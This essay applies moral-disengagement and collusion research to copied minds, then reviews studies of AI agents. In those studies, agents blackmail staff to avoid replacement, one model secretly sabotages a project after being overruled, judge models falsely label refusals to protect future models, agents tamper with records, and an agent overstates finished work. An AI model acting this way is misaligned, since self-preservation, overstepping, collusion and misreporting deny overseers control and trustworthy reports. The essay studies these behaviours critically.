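Suppose a company hires out three hundred copies of the engineer to the operator of a toll bridge. Sensors show a crack growing in one of the girders. Repairs would cost the operator months of tolls, and it would probably cancel the copies' contract to save money. It asks them to raise the level at which the sensors trigger a warning. Bandura describes eight forms of moral disengagement, and the copies could use all of them:

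- Noble purpose: ambulances use the bridge, so keeping it open saves lives.
- Soft words: the copies are "recalibrating the alert threshold".
- Flattering comparison: the next bridge along the river has no sensors at all.
- Blaming orders: the operator's chief engineer approved the change, so a collapse would be his fault.
- Spreading responsibility: one copy changes the number, another updates the manual and a third signs the monthly report, and none of them feels she has done much.
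- Playing down harm: steel bridges can carry cracks for years, and the sensors have been wrong before.
- Dehumanising the victims: drivers appear in the data only as "load events".
- Blaming the victims: the bridge would be safe if truck drivers obeyed the weight limit.

Several of these excuses are true, which makes them more dangerous. Ambulances do use the bridge, and the sensors have been wrong before. A careful engineer could believe every item on the list without getting any facts wrong. Bandura thinks the first three forms are the most powerful, because they turn a harmful act into something to be proud of.

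Employers would look for conscientiousness in anyone they copied, but it offers limited protection against workers harming others together. Bandura points out that people who disowned all responsibility would make poor staff, since they would work only when ordered to. The best functionaries feel a strong duty to their superiors but no responsibility for the harm that results from their work.

People also change gradually. Bandura describes a prison guard who helped at 126 executions by strapping the prisoner's legs to the chair. At first the guard thought about it when he got home, but eventually "it was just another job". Daily resets would keep a copy from hardening like this, but if a template were saved after six months of small compromises, every copy made from it would start out already hardened.

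Large harms usually need many contributors. Bandura traces the business of Frank Terpil, an American who sold weapons and torture equipment to dictators, and finds manufacturers, shippers, licensing agents and bankers who all considered their work respectable. He writes that evil on this scale takes "a lot of good people, doing a bit of it". In an economy of copied digital workers, copies of one good person could fill all of these roles.

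Bandura's theory is easier to illustrate than to test, since anyone can find excuses after an atrocity. He relies partly on the Stanford prison experiment, in which students playing guards mistreated students playing prisoners. That is weak evidence, because the organisers had encouraged the guards to be harsh. He also stresses that most people refuse to hurt somebody they see as a fellow human being, even under orders, a finding that gets less attention.

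### Bending the rules for an employer

People can serve their own side without lying. In a 1995 experiment by Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues, pairs of students negotiated over a lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist claimed $100,000 from a driver. Delay cost both sides money. When the students learned which side they were on before reading the evidence, 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% when they learned it afterward. Knowing their side first apparently led the students to form different ideas of what was fair from the same evidence. The engineer's copies could be biased in the same way, because they know who pays them before they look at any readings from the bridge.

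Some employees go further and break rules for their employer's benefit. Umphress, Bingham and Mitchell (2010) ran two field studies of this in *Unethical Behavior in the Name of the Company*. BYU News' *Why employees do bad things for companies they love* reports that they surveyed hundreds of workers anonymously, expecting those who identified strongly with their employer to be more willing to act unethically. Identification went with misconduct only among workers who also believed strongly in returning favours. In *When Employees Do Bad Things for Good Reasons*, Umphress and Bingham suggest that loyal employees overlook the moral side of what they do, which is close to Bandura's explanation.

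Surveys like these can't establish that loyalty causes the misconduct. Later reviews support part of this account. Luan, Zhao and colleagues, in *Exploring the antecedents of unethical pro-organizational behavior (UPB)*, combined 67 samples with 20,957 people and found that moral disengagement and identification with the employer were among the factors correlated with such acts.

But "well-meaning" may be too kind. *The role of self-interest in unethical pro-organizational behavior* (2024), another meta-analysis, found that unethical acts for an employer had an average correlation of 0.33 with measures of self-interest and only 0.09 with measures of concern for others. Many employees who shred a document for the company are probably also thinking of their next promotion. For copies on a subsistence wage, self-interest and concern for others would be hard to separate. If the bridge operator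 cancels the contract, nobody pays for the hardware that all three hundred run on, so a copy who hides the crack is protecting her employer, the other copies and herself.

### Lying together

*The collaborative roots of corruption* (Weisel and Shalvi, 2015) tested whether people lie more when a partner shares the profit. One player rolled a die in private and reported the number. The second player saw the report, rolled another die in private and reported that number. If the two reports matched, each player received that number in euros, so a pair of sixes earned them €6 each. Otherwise they got nothing. Each pair played twenty rounds, and nobody could check the dice.

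Honest players' reports would match in one round out of six. The table shows how often reports matched in the original German experiment, and the average for pairs with shared profits in a later review by Leib and colleagues.

| Players | Rounds with matching reports |
|---|---|
| Honest players, on average | 17% |
| One person rolling both dice | 55% |
| Pairs in which the second player got €1 whatever happened | 42% |
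| Pairs who both profited from a match | 82% |
| Pairs who both profited, average of 32 experimental conditions | 52% |

If every match beyond chance was a lie, people working alone lied about roughly 46% of the rolls that didn't match, and pairs in which both partners profited lied about 78%. Half of the second players in those pairs reported a match in all twenty rounds, making no effort to look honest. Lying also spread between partners. In the five pairs where the first player reported only sixes, the second player always claimed a match.

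Weisel and Shalvi got similar results in Britain. Doubling the stakes made no difference, but adding £2 to every payment, even when the reports didn't match, seemed to reduce the lying. The effect was only marginally significant. If it is real, copies living at subsistence may be more likely to lie, because they have no such extra income.

The original experiment had only twenty pairs in each condition, and its main result looks high compared with the average in a later meta-analysis. *Collaborative Dishonesty* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021) pooled 123 experimental conditions with 10,923 participants. On a scale where 0% is honesty and 100% is the most profitable lie, groups averaged about 36%, with 47% in laboratories and 13% in field settings. They also lied less when the cost fell on other participants or a charity instead of the researchers' budget. But partners still influenced how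 much people lied. When the first player reported a six every time, 68% of second players claimed a match every time, compared with 26% when the first player did not.

Research on dishonesty has a poor record, which is another reason for caution. Journals have retracted papers after allegations of fraud. Bartoš (2024), in *The untrustworthy evidence in dishonesty research*, examined 286 statistical tests from 99 articles published before 2019 and estimated that only about 38% of the significant results would be significant again in an exact repeat. Of the 61 articles with more than one test, 11 had results that looked too good to be true. The 99 articles came from *The Truth About Lies* (2019), a meta-analysis of individual dishonesty that itself found signs of publication bias. Data Colada, a blog that scrutinises behavioural research, argues that even the simplest studies in that meta-analysis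 are too different to combine. The same objection could apply to Leib and colleagues, whose studies varied enormously.

The experiment with pairs has held up better than most. Bartoš lists it among the experiments that were successfully replicated, and Leib and colleagues found no sign that published studies reported more lying than unpublished ones. It is reasonably safe to conclude that many people will lie for a shared profit, and that one partner's lying encourages the other's. It is less certain how much more people lie together than alone.

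### Three hundred workers with one conscience

An operator who orders workers to hide a crack takes a risk, because one of them might refuse and tell the police. Suppose each worker has a 1% chance of refusing. If *n* people decide independently, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>. If copies of the same person always decide alike, *n* is the number of different people who were copied, however many copies are working.

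| Workforce of 300 | Average number who refuse | Chance that anyone refuses | Chance that at least half refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 different people | 3 | 95% | Practically zero |
| 30 copies each of ten people | 3 | 10% | Practically zero |
| 300 copies of one person | 3 | 1% | 1% |

Copying one worker doesn't change the average number of refusals, but it makes the workers likely to all refuse or all comply. A workforce of different people is therefore far safer when a single witness could expose a harmful secret. But some harms can be stopped only by mass refusal, such as a massacre by an army with plenty of spare soldiers. Copies of one person have a small chance of stopping such a harm, while different people have almost none.

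The 1% for copies is the chance that the employer copied someone who would refuse, in which case all three hundred copies would refuse. An employer with good intentions could choose to copy such a person, but one with bad intentions could avoid her by trying the order on a single copy first.

Both ends of the table are exaggerated. Real colleagues are not independent, because they share a boss, hear the same excuses and watch each other. Leib and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen, where engineers worked together to cheat emissions tests. Three hundred people in one company may therefore act more like thirty independent people, which would lower the chance of a refusal to 26%.

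Copies of the same mind don't all see the same things. During the My Lai massacre in 1968, in which American soldiers killed hundreds of Vietnamese villagers, a helicopter pilot named Hugh Thompson saw the bodies from the air. He landed between the soldiers and a group of survivors, told his gunner to fire on the soldiers if they attacked, and got about a dozen people out. Bandura attributes this to Thompson's feeling for the victims, and says a terrified woman holding a baby moved him to act. Even if Thompson and the soldiers on the ground had been copies of one mind, he would have seen the massacre from a different position.

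Suppose every copy of the engineer would refuse if she understood that the bridge might fall, and each of the three hundred jobs has an independent 1% chance of making that clear. The chance that at least one copy refuses is then 95% again. That chance depends heavily on who decides what each copy sees. An operator who splits the work finely, calls the drivers "load events" and deletes each copy at the end of her shift can keep the chance of a refusal low even if every employee is honest.

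Copies can also miss the danger. If engineers overlook a certain kind of flaw 5% of the time, two independent reviewers will both miss it in one case in 400. An engineer and her copy, who has the same gap in her training, will both miss it in about one case in 20. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* found that copies of AI models already share mistakes in this way. Copies may also accept each other's excuses. A colleague with a different background might ask what "recalibrating" means, but a copy will find the word natural because she would have chosen it herself.

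### Harm that needs no excuse

Workers can sometimes cause harm together even when none of them does anything she would need to excuse. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose influence over their economies, cultures and governments as AI replaces them, even if nobody plots against them and every system does what its users ask.

Institutions serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think it may matter more that institutions can't run without people. In the United States, workers receive about 60% of national income and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, so most firms make money by selling things to people who can afford them because they work. If AI does all the work, firms and governments lose a reason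 to keep people healthy, educated and content, just as a ruler whose staff are copies no longer has to fear a general strike. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and tend to listen to them less.

Suppose copied workers run most of a country's offices. One copy at the finance ministry notices that data centres now pay most of the taxes, and recommends cheaper land for them. Another, in the education department, closes a college whose graduates no longer earn enough to justify its cost. A third, at the power company, sells electricity to the highest bidders, who are rarely households. All three could defend their decisions to an auditor. After twenty years of such decisions, people may be poorer and less skilled, and have little bargaining power.

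Kulveit and colleagues expect losses in one area to cause losses in others. Companies that profit from automation can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, which makes further automation easier. Attempts to help can also backfire. If the government replaces lost wages with a payment to everyone, citizens come to rely for their income on a government that no longer needs them.

In the milder outcome, people stay rich but decide very little. In the worse one, they can't compete with machines for land and energy, and struggle to meet basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent this, and that making each AI system obey its designers would not be enough.

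That argument is about AI in general, and emulations would change it somewhat. A copied official would still have human sympathies, and might bend a rule for a family that can't pay for heating. The government would also still need people of a kind, the copies, but it would need them to be productive, not necessarily happy, and it would have no similar reason to look after biological humans. If the copies are conscious, some people might not regard a world run for the copies' benefit as a loss, but copies who live at subsistence and whose owners can delete them would not be running that world.

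### Would people let it happen?

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of Kulveit's co-authors, answered the main objections in an interview with 80,000 Hours. He summed up the paper's central idea as "life can only get so bad when you're needed".

Many economists expect people to remain needed because even someone who is worse than a machine at everything can do the jobs where her disadvantage is smallest, leaving the machine free for the rest. Duvenaud accepts this in principle but thinks employers often won't find it worth the trouble. He notes that firms don't want to hire twelve-year-olds, even for a dollar an hour. The comparison is imperfect because the law also forbids hiring them, but his point about the trouble is sound. A team of copies running at ten times human speed would lose ten working days for every day it waited for a human colleague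 to reply.

People might also see what was happening and stop it, though Duvenaud argues that anyone who tried would lose out to competitors. Once machines operate more safely than surgeons, a hospital that insists on human surgeons will look reckless, even if its managers like them. He adds that people can see a disaster coming and still fail to prevent it, as with the First World War. But sometimes they do act in time, as when governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, even though their own industries made them.

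Duvenaud's biggest reason for hope is that people would have capable AI advisers on their side that could warn them which policies would take away their influence. But he doubts that good advice would make it easy for millions of people to act together, and he thinks a government may not let its citizens use advisers that are good at organising protests against it.

The historical evidence for the argument is also open to question. North Korea's rulers need their people's labour and treat them terribly, so being needed doesn't guarantee good treatment. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so a government with another source of money doesn't have to turn against its citizens. But Norway still needs its people to staff hospitals and pay taxes, and no country has yet been able to do without its population entirely.

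Kulveit and colleagues are probably right that people would tend to lose influence, because those who contribute less would have less bargaining power and would have to rely more on laws and habits that formed when they had plenty. It is much harder to say whether those laws and habits would last for decades, and the paper doesn't give a probability. Duvenaud, a coauthor, thinks the most likely course is a slow loss of influence followed by a sudden one, such as a coup, which would be easier once people had lost touch with what their government was doing.

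### From pairs of strangers to millions of copies

An emulation would inherit the original's habit of making excuses, so the kinds of self-justification Bandura describes should appear in copies too. It is much harder to say how strong they would be. Most groups in Leib and colleagues' review had two or three members, and the largest had six. Groups of three lied no more than pairs, so there is no trend to extrapolate to a group of a million. The participants were also mostly strangers playing for small sums, usually at no cost to anyone but the researchers. Hiding a crack in a bridge is far more serious, and many people who would lie about a die roll would refuse to do it.

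Averages over many people are a poor guide to how a workforce copied from one person would behave. Leib and colleagues describe an experiment that first sorted participants by how readily they followed rules. Pairs of rule-followers scored 16% on the scale of dishonesty, and pairs of rule-breakers scored 41%. An employer who copied one of the rule-followers might have a more honest workforce than any human company, at least while the rules were good, and in the toll bridge example the operator writes the rules.

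Copies would also know each other better than strangers do. A player in the die game who wants to cheat has to hint at it, for example by reporting one six after another, and hope that her partner goes along. A copy would already have a good idea of what her partner will tolerate. That might make it easier for copies to slip into cheating together, or it might make them more ashamed to suggest it, and experiments on ordinary people can't settle which. Researchers would have to watch many copies of one mind work under pressure, which they can do today only with AI agents.

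## Do today's AI agents behave like human workers?

AI agents are the closest thing to copied workers that anyone can study today. The 2026 study *Does overwork make agents Marxist?* tested whether bad working conditions change the political views agents express.

The researchers told each agent that it was "Worker C" on a team of four and asked it to summarise a technical document. Half the agents had a manager who soon accepted the summary and gave clear feedback. The other half had to revise adequate work five or six times for a manager who never explained why. The researchers also varied how polite the manager was, how fair the pay was, and whether low performers might be "shut down and replaced". They ran 3,680 sessions across all combinations, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Afterwards each agent answered a political survey on a scale from 1 to 7.

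Agents with the grinding job expressed slightly less faith in the legitimacy of the system, a drop of at most about a third of a point. The effect was clearest in Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 0.6 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen overworked agent would express less faith than a randomly chosen well-treated one about two times in three. Answers from one model probably vary much less than answers from different people, so a small shift can look large on this measure. Sonnet also became more supportive of unions and redistribution, but the other two models did not.

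Unequal pay, a curt manager and the threat of replacement made no big difference. People care a great deal about all three, so this result is odd if the agents were reacting as people do. The grinding sessions were also longer, so the study can't separate the effect of pointless rejection from that of a long conversation. A third group with five or six rounds of useful feedback would help separate them.

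In a follow-up with 320 sessions, agents wrote a short note for a future instance of themselves, and new agents read the notes before doing the easy version of the job. Those who read notes from the grinding job expressed less faith in the system, even though their own work was easy. The notes rarely mentioned politics, but they almost always described the working conditions. In one note, Gemini 3 Pro told its successor to "remember the feeling of having no voice". An owner who resets the engineer every night but lets her leave handover notes could have the same problem.

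Agents' memory also causes problems outside the laboratory. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classified 695 cases in which something had gone wrong between people and their agents. In 56 of them, the agent's behaviour had drifted over repeated use, and in 43 of those 56, the main cause was what the agent had kept from earlier exchanges.

The overwork study measured only what agents wrote. It didn't test whether they worked less carefully or sabotaged anything, though the researchers hope to test this next. Some agents also showed signs of knowing they were in an experiment. The researchers accept that the agents may have been playing the character of someone who does grinding work.

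### Why a language model might act like a tired worker

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a paper from Claude's developer, Anthropic, explains how a model could come to play such a part. In one example, a model continues a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue it well, the model has to represent what David wants and what he is likely to do about it. After enough training on human writing, a model can portray a huge range of characters.

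Developers then train the model to give helpful answers. Marks and colleagues think this second stage mostly selects and refines one character, the Assistant. On this view, it is reasonable to attribute human wishes to the Assistant but not to the model, just as readers discuss what David wants.

The best evidence for this comes from cases where training on a narrow task unexpectedly changes a model's other behavior. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code that nobody had asked for, it also began to express a wish to harm people. The same code had no such effect when the prompts in the training examples asked for insecure code. A programmer who leaves security holes in a client's software without being asked is probably malicious, but one who does it on request may have a harmless reason, such as teaching a class. The training seems to have changed the model's representation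 of who was speaking.

The Assistant also borrows from fiction about machines. When researchers gave Claude Opus 4 the start of a sentence about its secret goal, it wrote that the goal was making paperclips, a stock example in stories about AI takeover. Its training probably didn't reward an interest in paperclips. An agent that threatens revenge on its employer could similarly be copying a film about robots rather than an angry worker.

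The rival view compares the model to a shoggoth, an alien monster from horror fiction, wearing a human mask. On this view, the model has its own goals and plays the Assistant only while doing so is useful. Marks and colleagues contrast this with the view that the model is like an operating system, which runs the Assistant but has no goals of its own. They are unsure which view is closer to the truth.

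One of their experiments fits poorly with the operating-system view. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was tossing a coin to choose between a task that Claude likes and one that it avoids. When the model continued the message, the coin landed on the preferred task 88% of the time and on the other task 1% of the time. Before the second stage of training, the model did not show this bias. The Assistant's preferences had therefore affected what the model wrote as the user. This could be a sign that the model itself wants something, or training the Assistant may simply have changed how the model writes other speakers too.

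The essay *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* argues that the persona account roughly fits current models but probably won't keep fitting, because developers increasingly train models by rewarding correct answers to mathematical and programming problems, which is not how people acquire their values. Marks and colleagues reply, in effect, that they did not find the account any less useful as such training grew substantially in 2025. Schneier on Security's *AI & Humans* (2026) suggests another source of the likeness. Groups of agents may behave like human teams because their designers modelled them on human teams.

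If the persona account is right, dangerous behaviour in AI should have familiar causes, such as ambition, paranoia and resentment. Marks and colleagues warn that a model might portray an Assistant who resents menial labour and sabotages its developer. Researchers have to know what produces such behaviour to predict when it will happen.

### Telling a motive from a role

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, warn that human-like behaviour has fooled researchers before. In the 1970s, several teams thought they had taught apes to use language. One chimpanzee, Washoe, signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the signs.

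Summerfield and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, see similar mistakes in research on scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues goals that conflict with those of the people in charge. They say too many studies rely on striking anecdotes, lack control conditions, or put the model in a story that leads it towards misconduct. They suggest replacing the sinister story with a harmless one. For example, researchers might report that a model resists shutdown because it wavers between an order to shut down and an order to finish its work. If it wavers just as often when given conflicting instructions about which of two desserts to recommend, it may only be confused.

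That idea can be extended to other explanations:

| Possible cause | What to change | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| A motive | Who benefits from the act | The agent acts differently |
| A familiar story | The plot, keeping the same conflict | The behaviour becomes rarer in a dull plot |
| The prompt | Phrases that urge boldness or success at any cost | The behaviour becomes rarer without them |

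In *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization*, Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) show how readily a model plays a role. They had a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, impersonate 3,309 people based on their answers to an American survey. A second agent then spent thirty turns trying to make each persona's beliefs more extreme. In a control condition, it discussed the same topics neutrally. The pressure made the personas' beliefs more extreme, especially beliefs they already held dear.

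The pressure also worked on beliefs that the persona had called unimportant. The options included "Mountains are more inspiring than beaches", yet these personas became more willing to donate money and even to go to war. Hardly any real person would respond like that. The control condition shows that the pressure changed the answers, but the model may just have been portraying its idea of a fanatic.

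### Ambition

In fictional office scenarios that researchers published in 2025, models sometimes blackmailed an employee to avoid being replaced. Summerfield and colleagues object that the blackmail scenario ruled out other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Elstner reports that agents tested in four more realistic settings almost never took opportunities to protect themselves or gain resources. The highest rate was 3%, for one model in one setting. Prompts written to encourage independence and determination could push the rate very high, but phrases taken from the prompts of real commercial agents rarely did.

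Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues (2026) got a similar result in *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity* when they planted opportunities to scheme in coding tasks at Google. Gemini models schemed only when the prompt urged them to act independently or gave them a hidden goal, and even then only sometimes. The better-controlled studies therefore mostly suggest that ambition in AI agents comes from the prompt.

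A low rate of misconduct in tests may partly reflect models behaving well because they recognise the test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) mentions an experiment that suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signals that it was in a test. Its rate of blackmail in the original scenario rose from 0% to about 7%. Similarly, an emulated engineer who leaves an unguarded bank account alone might do so only because they suspect a test.

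Lynch and colleagues also found one model that often deceived its employer. In their scenario, an agent has worked on an AI research project for two months and objects to the next experiment, which it thinks would harm another AI system. The project lead overrules the agent and restricts where it can post. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs, and in 11 of those it kept this secret. Of the eleven other models, only one interfered secretly, in one of 20 runs, though most sometimes stopped or changed the work and told the team.

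This looks more like principle or wounded pride than ambition. But the scenario cast the agent as a capable employee whose boss had snubbed it, so the model may have been following a pattern common in the human stories it was trained on. In 12 of the 20 runs, Gemini also wrote that it might be in a test, although it was only slightly more likely to act secretly in those runs than in the others.

The testing tool, Petri, may have contributed to the behaviour Lynch and colleagues observed. In Petri, another AI, called the auditor, plays the people around the agent. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports that Petri's standard auditors often nudge agents towards misconduct, and compares them with auditors that only observe. Repeating the sabotage scenario with a neutral auditor and a quarrel about file formats instead of harm to an AI would show how much of the behaviour came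 from the plot.

### Loyalty

The same researchers ran a much better controlled test of whether models protect one another. They collected 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction either to help cause distress in AI systems or to support mass surveillance. They then asked other models to judge whether it had followed the instruction, so the correct answer was always no.

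The researchers then varied what they told the judges about how developers would use the label. The table shows how often Claude Mythos Preview falsely answered that Sonnet had complied, in 90 attempts per condition.

| What the judge was told | False labels |
|---|---|
| An honest label will train future models not to refuse | 86% |
| Nothing about the effect of the label | 28% |
| A false label will train future models not to comply | 17% |
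| As in the first row, with a stricter definition of compliance | 7% |
| As in the first row, with an option to decline | 4% |

The transcripts and the correct answer stayed the same throughout, so misreading can't explain the difference between the first and third rows. Claude Opus 4.8 changed even more, from 74% to 3%. Something in these models works like a preference about what happens to future models. Four models from other companies gave false labels between 1% and 14% of the time in the first condition. That comparison is unfair to Claude, because Lynch and colleagues chose refusals that Claude models tend to approve of.

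It is less clear that this preference is loyalty. In some of its reasoning, Opus 4.8 objected to changing "future versions of me", which resembles loyalty to family. Other judges objected to making any AI obey harmful requests, which is closer to loyalty to a principle. Every model that refused was a Claude model, so the experiment can't distinguish these motives. To tell them apart, researchers could attribute the same refusals to a competitor's model, or show the judges a Claude model refusing for a trivial reason.

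An owner of copied engineers would need to know why one copy covers for another. If she hides another copy's mistakes out of loyalty, he can hire an inspector copied from a different person. If she hides sabotage because she agrees with it, an unrelated inspector with the same principles might hide it too. Lynch and colleagues point out that their two findings could combine, with one agent sabotaging a project and another clearing it because it shares the objection.

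### Excuses

When the judges gave a false label, they often found a way to call it true. Some reasoned that by refusing, Sonnet had complied with Anthropic's guidelines, which were its real instructions. Others decided that "operator" must mean Anthropic rather than the person giving the orders. Both arguments closely resemble the engineer's "recalibrating the alert threshold".

The stricter definition removed that excuse by stating that a refusal counts as non-compliance even when made for ethical reasons. Mythos Preview's false labels fell from 86% to 7%, but it rarely gave the honest label instead. In 76% of attempts it returned no valid label, usually because it openly refused to judge. These results fit the explanation that the excuse had made the false label acceptable. A clearer question would also reduce honest mistakes, but the third row of the table suggests that such mistakes were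 a small part of the problem.

A model's written reasoning is weak evidence of why it did something. Summerfield and colleagues describe a study in which researchers gave models a hint about the right answer. The hint often changed the answer, but the models mentioned relying on it only 20% to 30% of the time. If a model's reasoning includes an excuse, the excuse may have led to the act, or the model may have written it because people in that position often write such things.

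Lynch and colleagues also tested whether agents would accept an excuse from somebody else. In the scenario, a fictional company founder has paid himself $35,000 and wants the payment removed from a file that investors might see, calling the entry outdated and confusing. In one run, GPT-5.5 deleted the entry but refused when he later asked it to rewrite the board's minutes. Across thirteen models, agents tampered with company records in 119 of 260 runs. The researchers had searched for scenarios that produce failures, so this is not an estimate of how often agents commit fraud at work.

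The agents gained nothing from the fraud, and simple obedience would explain most of it. Researchers could test whether the founder's excuse mattered by having him ask for the same deletion without giving a reason.

The same model didn't always make the same choice. GPT-5.5 tampered with records in 13 of 20 runs. In others it recognised the fraud and refused to go on, or warned the investors without permission. So we can't assume that copies of one of these agents will all comply or all refuse. Some of the variation came from the AI playing the founder, whose messages differed between runs, but real clients would vary too. Agents exposed wrongdoing much less often than they refused to take part in it. In a scenario about a company that misreports a safety test, they sent confidential information to outsiders in only 9 of 260 runs.

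Agents also sometimes exaggerate their own work. Fortune (2026) describes a user who asked Claude to check and correct 80 files. Claude reported finishing them all but had opened only 11. A human assistant who did that would be bluffing, but an agent might have lost track of a long task, or learned in training that reports that look complete score better. One way to check would be to tell the agent in advance that an unfinished job is acceptable. An agent that was covering up would then have less reason to exaggerate, while one that had lost count would still make the mistake.

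### From agents to emulations

If the engineer were an accurate emulation, her resentment would not be role-play, because it would come from the same processes as in the original's brain. The low rates of scheming among AI agents are weak evidence about how she would behave. Developers train agents to accept shutdown and serve their users, whereas she would arrive with a human fear of death and a wish to run the department. She may also react more strongly to unfair pay and threats than the overwork study suggests. But experiments that push a model into an extreme role probably exaggerate how easily anyone could radicalise her, since she would not go to war over the merits of mountains.

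Some findings depend less on what kind of mind does the work, so they are more likely to apply to emulations, though the effects could be much larger or smaller. A note about bad treatment can influence any reader who cares how her employer behaves, even if she no longer remembers the treatment herself. A judge who cares about the consequences of a verdict has a reason to bias it, whether the judge is a person or a program.

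The research methods would transfer to emulations best of all. Psychologists can't test the same person under two sets of conditions from an identical starting point, but researchers could start two hundred copies of an emulation from one saved state, give half of them pointless revisions, and attribute any difference beyond chance to the revisions. If the emulation is conscious, though, the experiment would mistreat a hundred people to see what they do. The researchers who overworked the AI agents said they had not needed approval from an ethics board, "for now". Repeating their study on the engineer would mean giving pointless work to 1,840 copies of her and warning the same number that they might be deleted.

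## Would copied minds stay human-like?

An accurate copy of the engineer starts with the engineer's motives. Predictions about her ambition, loyalty and excuses hold only as long as she keeps those motives. Long experience could change her, her owner could edit her, and competition could replace her with less human-like minds. She may also have been less human than she seemed from the start, if her makers used machine learning to fill gaps in their model of the engineer's brain.

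### A century by the weekend

*Alignment as uploading with more steps*, a 2025 LessWrong post, argues that a typical emulation would care at least a little about the person it was copied from, and would protect that person if it ever became powerful enough to do so. The post makes an exception for an emulation run 10,000 times faster than its surroundings until it goes insane.

At that speed, a copy of the engineer lives through 27 years in a calendar day. If a biological friend takes a minute to answer her question, she waits a week. She would soon talk only to other fast copies, and if they talked one another into something monstrous, nobody outside would have time to object. By the fifth day she would be older than 122, the longest human lifespan on record, and no psychologist knows what people are like beyond that age.

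Early hardware probably wouldn't allow such speeds. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 forum post, estimates that the first emulations could run at up to about five times human speed, because thousands of processors would have to synchronise after every tenth of a millisecond of simulated brain activity. At that speed, the engineer would need 24 years to reach the record.

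An emulation could also change without going mad. The 2025 post predicts that she will drift away from her original's state of mind over time unless somebody takes steps to prevent it, and proposes that she keep studying her original. She would need to do this even to keep understanding what the original wants, and sharing those wants is harder.

This remedy has practical problems. With present scanning methods, the original would be dead. If she were alive, she would supply one day of new behaviour for every 27 years that the fastest copy lived. It is also possible to study people closely without caring about them, as con artists do. An owner could instead reset the copy, but that would erase everything the copy had learned.

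One commenter says his own values have changed in ten years, so a faster copy of him would soon diverge. The author replies that people usually endorse such changes. The commenter thinks this proves little, because people judge past changes by their current values and would probably approve of whatever values they ended up with.

Emulations could be checked for change by asking their earlier selves, which is impossible with ordinary people. If an emulated engineer had worked for fifty years, her owner could start a copy from a file saved on her first morning, show her the older copy's decisions, and ask whether she approves. Her answer would be useful, provided the older copy hadn't briefed her first.

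### Edits that pay

Small changes to a brain's chemistry can alter a person noticeably. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* gives the examples of antidepressants, which change how people process emotion, and benzodiazepines, which impair the formation of memories. Making someone much more intelligent would be a far larger change, with side effects that are harder to foresee.

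Suppose an owner doubles the engineer's output through 35 small edits, and each edit unintentionally makes her 1% less troubled by other people's distress, which nobody measures. By the end, her concern has fallen by about 30%, though each version seems almost identical to the one before. A tester would notice the change only by comparing the latest version with the first and checking how each reacts to other people's distress.

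An owner who refused to make such edits might go out of business. A commenter on *Alignment as uploading with more steps* asks which corporation would win if one used only faithful emulations and its rival built custom minds. The custom minds in this example can hold a million items in working memory, where a person holds about seven, and can split into several personas and merge again.

The author suggests that emulations might stay human-like if governments banned reckless modifications, if most companies adopted reasonable standards early and kept control of most resources, or if emulations learned to improve themselves without losing their values. The first two would work only if the rules applied to every serious competitor, and nobody knows how to do the third. The author also expects staying human-like to be more than a constant-factor disadvantage, so faithful emulations would fall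 further behind as other minds improved.

Emulations might also start out much more expensive than human workers. The 2026 post estimates that running one would cost about $40,000 an hour, which is 40 to 200 times the price of a senior professional's time, even allowing for the emulation's speed. An owner paying that much would want to remove anything the job didn't need. *Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?*, a forum discussion, hypothesizes that human emulations would be a very brief stage, because something more productive would be available almost as soon as they existed.

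### What competition would keep

Even if owners never edited the minds, the mix of minds would change because some lineages would multiply faster than others. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom describes two bad outcomes this could lead to, presenting them as possibilities rather than forecasts.

In the first scenario, uploads start buying mental functions from outside suppliers. The engineer stops doing her own arithmetic because a specialist module does it better. Later she gives up planning, and eventually perhaps judgement. The economy could end up consisting of modules that trade with one another and are very good at engineering but have no conscious experience. Karnofsky's thought experiment about replacing neurons one at a time is little reassurance here, because his devices do exactly what the neurons did, whereas these modules would win customers by working differently.

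In the second scenario, minds remain conscious but give up play, humour, music and much else that people live for. These activities may have evolved partly as displays of ability that are hard to fake, like a peacock's tail. If employers can test a copy's abilities directly, the copy gains nothing from spending time on such displays.

How fast this would happen depends on how much a taste for play reduces the number of successors a copy leaves. Suppose half of all copies like to make music, and in each round of copying the musicians leave slightly fewer successors than the others. The table shows how long musicians would take to fall from half the population to 1%.

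| Shortfall in successors per round | Rounds needed | If a round takes a month | If a round takes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 457 | 38 years | 457 years |
| 5% | 90 | 7.5 years | 90 years |
| 20% | 21 | Under 2 years | 21 years |

Near the subsistence wage, a small difference in output can decide whether anyone copies a worker at all, so the lower rows are a better guide to what would happen under strong competition. Playing music might also make musicians work better, much as Hanson says breaks and friendships make people more productive, but competition would then preserve only as much music as raised their total output. It is harder to predict whether consciousness would survive, but it may come with abilities that every capable mind needs, in which case it would.

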